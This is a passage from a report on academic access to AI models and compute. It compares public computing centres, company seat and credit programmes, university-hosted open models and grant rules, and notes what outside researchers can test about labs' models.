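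There isn't much evidence on how access to language models affects the way researchers learn. In one experiment, students with unrestricted access to a language model did better on practice exercises but worse once they lost the model. A tutor that gave hints instead of answers prevented the harm, but those students did no better afterwards than students who had never had a model. The experiment was in general education, and a doctoral student who spends years on one problem might learn differently.

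The evidence on hiring comes from studies of the wider labor market. One, with data up to September 2025, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to language models fell by about 16% relative to others. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations rose by over 8%. Another study, of 62 million workers, found that firms that adopted generative AI hired fewer juniors while senior employment kept rising. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that both studies are observational and that neither is about research.

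They also consider the opposite outcome. When steam engines became more efficient, Britain burned more coal, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. Cheaper research could likewise make more questions worth pursuing and create more work for people who choose among them. They call this a possibility and recommend that funders pay for training as a shared long-term asset, so that it doesn't depend on each group's own calculations.

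### What outsiders can check

Universities and independent groups also test companies' claims about their models. How much compute and access they need depends on the kind of study, as the table shows for AI safety research.

| Kind of study | What it requires | Who can do it outside the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and plans for limiting the damage a model could do | Mostly people's time | Nearly anyone |
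| Testing how a released model behaves | Tokens and the seller's permission | Most groups, for short tests |
| Reading a model's internal calculations | Its parameters and enough chips to hold them | Groups with open-weight models |
| Finding out how training causes a flaw | Many training runs at several sizes | Most groups, for small models only |
| Checking a lab's claims about an unreleased model | Early access, internal records and staff | Evaluators that the lab invites |

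Short behavioural tests are cheap. Ten thousand questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $800 in output at Fable 5.2's price. Tests of agents on long tasks cost far more, and some tests need permission as well as money. For example, Fable 5.2 is restricted in biology and cybersecurity, so a researcher without fuller access can't find out how dangerous the model would be in those subjects.

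Studying a large model's internals takes more hardware than many academics have. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or about 13 H100s. Four 80-gigabyte A100s hold 320 gigabytes, so a typical university researcher can study the internals of mid-sized open models but not the largest ones. Their findings may not apply to closed models such as Claude, whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

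Training studies face the problem described earlier for the optimizer, because the largest runs take most of the compute. A safety researcher who suspects that a flaw appears only in large models has to train large models to find out. Dragan seems to have needed DeepMind for this. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, announced in July 2026, minutes after winning a Fields Medal, that he would soon join OpenAI's safety division, though his reasons may differ from Dragan's.

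There are few figures on how much compute safety researchers outside the labs have. One known case is the $400,000 of OpenAI credits behind the METR and Redwood Research report mentioned earlier, which is more than twice what a machine with eight A100s cost in 2024. Such gifts can make outside research dependent on the companies it is meant to check, a risk that Marciniak raises for universities in general.

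Companies have their own reasons to look for flaws, since a flawed model is a worse product, and only they can observe how millions of people use their systems. Besiroglu and colleagues accept this but doubt it is enough, because customers can't easily judge the risks of AI, some harms affect people who aren't customers, and a company that tests for months may lose to one that doesn't. They also expected outsiders to see less of the work as companies came to dominate large models.

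Their own evidence for this was a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models. About 81% of the all-academic teams released their code. The estimated rate for all-company teams was about 32 percentage points lower, though the small sample makes this imprecise. Later data on notable models fits the prediction. In 2020, about as many notable models came with open training code as without it. In 2025, 80 of the 95 came without it and only four had fully open code, according to Stanford HAI. Paid access was the most common form of release, used for 45 models.

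Invited evaluators see much more than this, but a lab can keep their evidence from the public, as Anthropic did with much of METR's. The public then has to trust the evaluator's judgement, which is better than trusting only the company's.

Chesterman and Loy advise universities to stop competing at the frontier and instead judge and curate research. In many subjects a university can do that with a library and good people, but in AI it can judge only what companies let it see, often after a delay. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, for example, most outside researchers waited five months for an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities.

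## What shared computing and free access programmes achieve

To narrow these gaps, governments fund computing centres that researchers can apply to use, companies give academics free subscriptions or credits, and some universities run open-weight models on their own machines. These programmes supply different inputs, so a group that needs GPUs gets little help from free tokens.

### Public computing centres

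The newest American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its pilot has distributed computing time and credits contributed by government agencies and companies. Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million for a permanent operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (UC San Diego Today, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). NSF also gave San Diego $24.5 million for a platform that helps scientists find and share data (Hoke 2026, *Building the Future of AI Accessibility*).

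The $35 million NAIRR award equals what OpenAI spent on R&D compute about every day and a half in 2025. This comparison somewhat understates NAIRR's computing resources, because the award funds an organisation to run the scheme and most of the computing comes from elsewhere.

An older NSF programme, ACCESS, allocates time on shared research computers in tiers. Small requests get quick approval, and large ones go through competitive review. It has served more than 2,000 institutions, but a few kinds of university use most of the capacity. Allen and Taufer found that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at leading research universities made up about 71% of users of the national machines and took about three quarters of the computing time. (ACCESS replaced an earlier programme in 2022, so most of those years predate it.)

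These shares imply that a user at a leading university got only about 1.2 times as much time as a user elsewhere, so most of the inequality is in who becomes a user. Bigger machines wouldn't fix that, but help with applications and training might. Short deadlines probably make it worse. The US Department of Energy opened a $293 million AI-for-science competition in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later, which favours universities that already have teams and proposal staff.

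Funding for these schemes is also uncertain. The NSF award behind ACCESS ends in 2027. NSF has announced regional hubs, which its release describes as partnerships with state and local governments. NCSA, the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, joined a separate Schmidt Science Computing Network in November (NCSA, 2026).

Other countries have built large public machines that are easier to compare with a lab's stock of chips. The three in the table opened in 2025 and use Nvidia chips with about the same peak speed as an H100.

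| Machine | Where | Chips | Share of OpenAI's R&D compute at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Bristol, UK | 5,448 | 0.6% |
| ABCI 3.0 | Kashiwa, Japan | 6,128 | 0.7% |
| JUPITER | Jülich, Germany, part-funded by the EU | About 24,000 | 2.7% |

These machines are small next to a frontier lab's, but large enough for some serious training. At the speed assumed earlier for training, JUPITER could do the 5.8 × 10^24 operations of Kimi K2.5's final run in about 11 days, and Isambard-AI could do them in about seven weeks. The machine's other users, who include climate scientists, physicists and biologists, would have to stop using it in the meantime. The experiments that lead up to such a run would take several times as much compute as the run itself.

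A more realistic use of shared computing is to confirm a method that a small group has found. Moonshot's 16-billion-parameter test of Muon would take four A100s nearly eight years, but 100 chips on a public machine only five weeks. A national centre can give that much time to a few groups a year, but not to every group with a promising optimizer, so a committee has to choose among them in advance.

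### Free seats and credits from companies

In July 2026 OpenAI announced the largest company programme, *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which offered 100,000 researchers free access through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. By 10 August OpenAI had more than 13,000 applications for up to five seats each, or up to 65,000 seats in total, and held a lottery for the first 10,000. If every applicant had been eligible and had wanted all five seats, about 15% would have won.

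In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers and promised 50,000 new first-come, first-served grants. These provide ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, instead of the ChatGPT Pro offered in the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), OpenAI said that most pilot users would have stayed within the Plus limits, and that the change would let it reach more teams.

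Anthropic opened 10,000 seats in August. Standard seats are free for a year, and premium seats, which allow five times as much use, cost $15 a month. Anthropic also gives credits of up to $50,000 a project through its separate AI for Science programme. In October it extended that programme through partnerships with 20 foundations, institutions and research groups, listed in *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (Anthropic, 2026).

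| Offer | Who can apply | What a group gets | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Researchers at selected universities with a high level of research activity | Up to five Pro seats | 12 months |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Faculty and postdocs in seven scientific fields who have published in the past three years | Up to three Plus seats | Up to 12 months |
| Anthropic seats, August 2026 | Heads of labs at universities and non-profit institutes | 1 to 25 seats, free or $15 a month each | 12 months |
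| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits | Not stated |

The rules leave out many people. OpenAI's seven fields are all in science, mathematics and engineering, so an economist or a historian can't apply. Students can't apply either, though they can join a professor's workspace, according to the University of Oklahoma's staff guide, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. The guide also tells researchers not to put protected health information in the workspace. Biologists and chemists can get Anthropic's seats too, but they have to use its Opus models because of Fable's limits in biology.

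Seats suit some kinds of work much better than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira got about $3,750 of metered use from a $200 subscription in four weeks. If a $20 seat allows a tenth of that, it would run one GPT-6.2 Astra agent for about 95 hours in four weeks, or a little over half of office hours. Anthropic's seats also come with monthly credits for its programming interface (API), worth $20 for a standard seat and $100 for a premium one, according to its help page *Claude Team plan for scientists*. The credits go into a pool capped at $500 a group, so a group with 25 premium seats gets the same amount as a group with five. At the earlier rate for Fable 5.2, $500 pays for one agent working office hours.

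Most scientists don't seem to want more than this yet. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 people in OpenAI's programme. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of the answers. By the test used earlier, many of these people are already token-rich. However, all three researchers work for OpenAI or are paid by it, and the study covers people in the first months of a free offer. People who have never had enough tokens to run ten agents may not have learned how to use that many.

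Evidence that the seats improve research is weaker. Participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, but OpenAI had no comparison group, and people often misjudge how long work would have taken them. The summer lottery divided eligible applicants at random, so OpenAI could easily test the effect by comparing the winners' and losers' papers in a year or two.

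The project credits are large enough for more ambitious work. At Fable 5.2's rate, $50,000 buys about 16,800 agent-hours, or 23 agents running day and night for a month. That is 25 times the roughly $2,000 that OpenAI's ten open problems cost, but the output tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof would have used up more than 100 such grants.

The programmes cost the companies very little. At list price, 200,000 Plus seats for a year are worth $48 million, about 0.1% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. A year of 10,000 standard Claude seats is worth about $2.4 million at the price given in the University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists*. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every 70 minutes in the first half of 2026. Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* that falling inference costs make such gifts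 affordable. That is a reason to think they could grow.

### What recipients depend on

The companies set the terms and can change them. Within four months OpenAI moved new grants to a plan that costs a tenth as much, although earlier recipients kept their terms. Anthropic can change or end its offer at any time, but promises existing groups their price for the rest of the 12 months. After that, seats renew automatically at whatever the price is then, and the lab needs a payment card on file from the start. Use beyond a seat's allowance costs the normal rate. A group that makes no requests for 90 days can lose the discount.

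A lab that builds its analysis around one company's agents during a free year will find it hard to switch. Such offers are an ordinary sales technique, and the academics still get useful tools in the meantime. Relying on the company is more awkward for researchers who test its models for flaws.

Both companies say they don't train on participants' data by default. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, adds that the company may study how participants use ChatGPT and publish aggregate results.

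### From an award to permitted use

Researchers who win an award aren't always allowed to use it. Universities have rules on data, security and contracts, and some apply them to free software. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between having an award and having permission to use it.

Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the public terms of 15 academic access schemes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Six came from frontier labs, and the others included NAIRR and credits handed out by Stanford and the University of Toronto. Each scheme was scored twice, separately, against the same list of questions, both times with help from a language model. Nine of the ten stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access lasted, and seven reported nothing about use or results. The terms of eight schemes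 in one scoring, and nine in the other, did not clearly show that a winner could start the intended work without further action by the university.

That last result is easy to overstate because it counts possible and unclear obstacles along with definite ones. The full scores show only one definite obstacle, in one of the two passes, and the passes agreed on this question for only five of the ten schemes. Lavinda expected to find many hidden requirements and found three. The main problem with the terms is missing information, and they can improve quickly. OpenAI's academic programme was among the six with no stated length in September, and its help page now gives one.

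She also followed one award, a 25-seat workspace she had won for her own research group, through a US university. The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. An automated system opened a ticket, but nobody had replied after 18 days, or by the time she published.

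We can't tell how common such delays are from one case reported by the person waiting, but we can see how this one happened. She followed the university's detailed policy, but it did not specify who decides or how soon. For a 12-month offer that starts at sign-up, 18 days is about 5% of the free period. Some universities handle this better. Maryland's engineering school, for example, publishes a page explaining how a free Claude workspace would fit alongside the school's own plan and whom labs should email first.

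Lavinda proposes that companies report how many awards lead to any use, how long first use takes, and how many groups are still working after, for example, 90 days. Companies could probably collect this from their own records, except for the university's decision. Without such reporting, a company can count a seat as access even if nobody has logged in.

### Models that universities run themselves

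A university that hosts an open-weight model avoids a company's terms and a separate privacy review for each outside service. *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop in Delft in March 2026, where more than 80 people from Dutch universities and related organisations compared their experience. The observations come from people who run or want such services, and the paper doesn't claim that they are representative.

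A shared service can run on modest equipment. Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, runs several open models on two GPUs and has handled up to about 35 users at once. TULIP, at Delft University of Technology, uses three Nvidia L40S chips. SURF, the Dutch universities' shared IT organisation, is piloting a national service, and Germany's Helmholtz research centres run a larger one called Blablador.

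Agents strain these services far more than people do. Blablador had to limit how fast users could send requests once agents became common, and SURF reported a similar experience. Ahmed and colleagues report that benchmarking and agents cause sudden spikes in demand that are often much larger than ordinary use. A service that can provide a chatbot for every student may therefore be unable to run ten agents for one research group.

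Staffing is another limit. Blablador was largely one person's project before its team grew to four, and it is hiring more people. Research grants usually pay for individual projects, so it is unclear who should pay for a service that the whole university uses. High Dutch electricity prices can make a commercial service cheaper than a local one that often sits idle.

Several people at the workshop thought that a model "six months behind" the best would be good enough for many academic purposes. That matches the measured lag of open-weight models, but the measurements cover the best open models, which are very large. A trillion-parameter model needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, and three L40S GPUs together have 144. A university with two or three GPUs is therefore further behind than the measured lag suggests, unless it buys more hardware or uses a shared national service.

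Hosting models locally has two advantages for research. Data can stay at the university, which matters for interviews and patient records. The model also stays the same for as long as the university keeps it, whereas a company may withdraw a model halfway through a study and force researchers to repeat their experiments.

### Paying for tokens from a grant

Researchers who need more than a free seat provides have to pay for tokens, and grant rules were written for other kinds of purchase. US federal rules require a cost to be reasonable and assignable to the project that benefits. Metered use fits these rules fairly well, because a group can keep a separate account for each project. A flat monthly subscription is harder to assign when a student uses it for several projects and for personal tasks.

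Overhead rules also favour hardware. Under the 2024 revision, universities cannot charge overhead on equipment costing $10,000 or more, but they can on most services. At a 50% overhead rate, a $20,000 GPU server costs the grant $20,000, while $20,000 of tokens costs it $30,000. Some universities waive overhead on cloud computing, but the waiver may or may not cover tokens.

US federal agencies encouraged AI in their funding notices but seldom attached conditions to its use, according to an analysis by Bateyko and Levy that Lavinda cites. The analysis covered more than 40,000 notices and looked closely at the 407 that mentioned AI.

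A campus licence doesn't necessarily provide full access either. At the University of Illinois, the basic ChatGPT seat covers the fast everyday model, but reasoning models and the Codex coding agent require paid credits.

### Which research each remedy allows

For each kind of study discussed earlier, the table shows what each remedy adds for a group with few resources of its own.

| Kind of research | Public computing centre | Company seats or credits | University-hosted models |
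|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, writing and coding help | Little | Yes, with a seat | Yes, with weaker models |
| Theory done by many agents | Open models only | Yes, with project credits | Rarely, because of request limits |
| Comparing training methods at several sizes | Yes, up to tens of billions of parameters for a few groups | No | No |
| Reading the internals of a large open model | Yes | No | Only if users can reach the parameters |
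| Analysing patients' records | Depends on the centre's security | Not in OpenAI's academic workspaces | Yes |
| Checking a lab's unreleased model | No | No | No |

Automated experiments need both model credits and GPU time. Suppose a group wins $50,000 of Anthropic credits and uses them to run agents on training experiments, as Karpathy did, with one H100 for each agent. The 16,800 agent-hours would require 16,800 GPU-hours, which would cost about $34,000 to rent. But each of the ten schemes that Lavinda studied mostly gives out one thing, such as seats, credits or computing time, and only one has a mixed award. The group would have to apply for its agents and GPUs separately, and might not get both in the same months.
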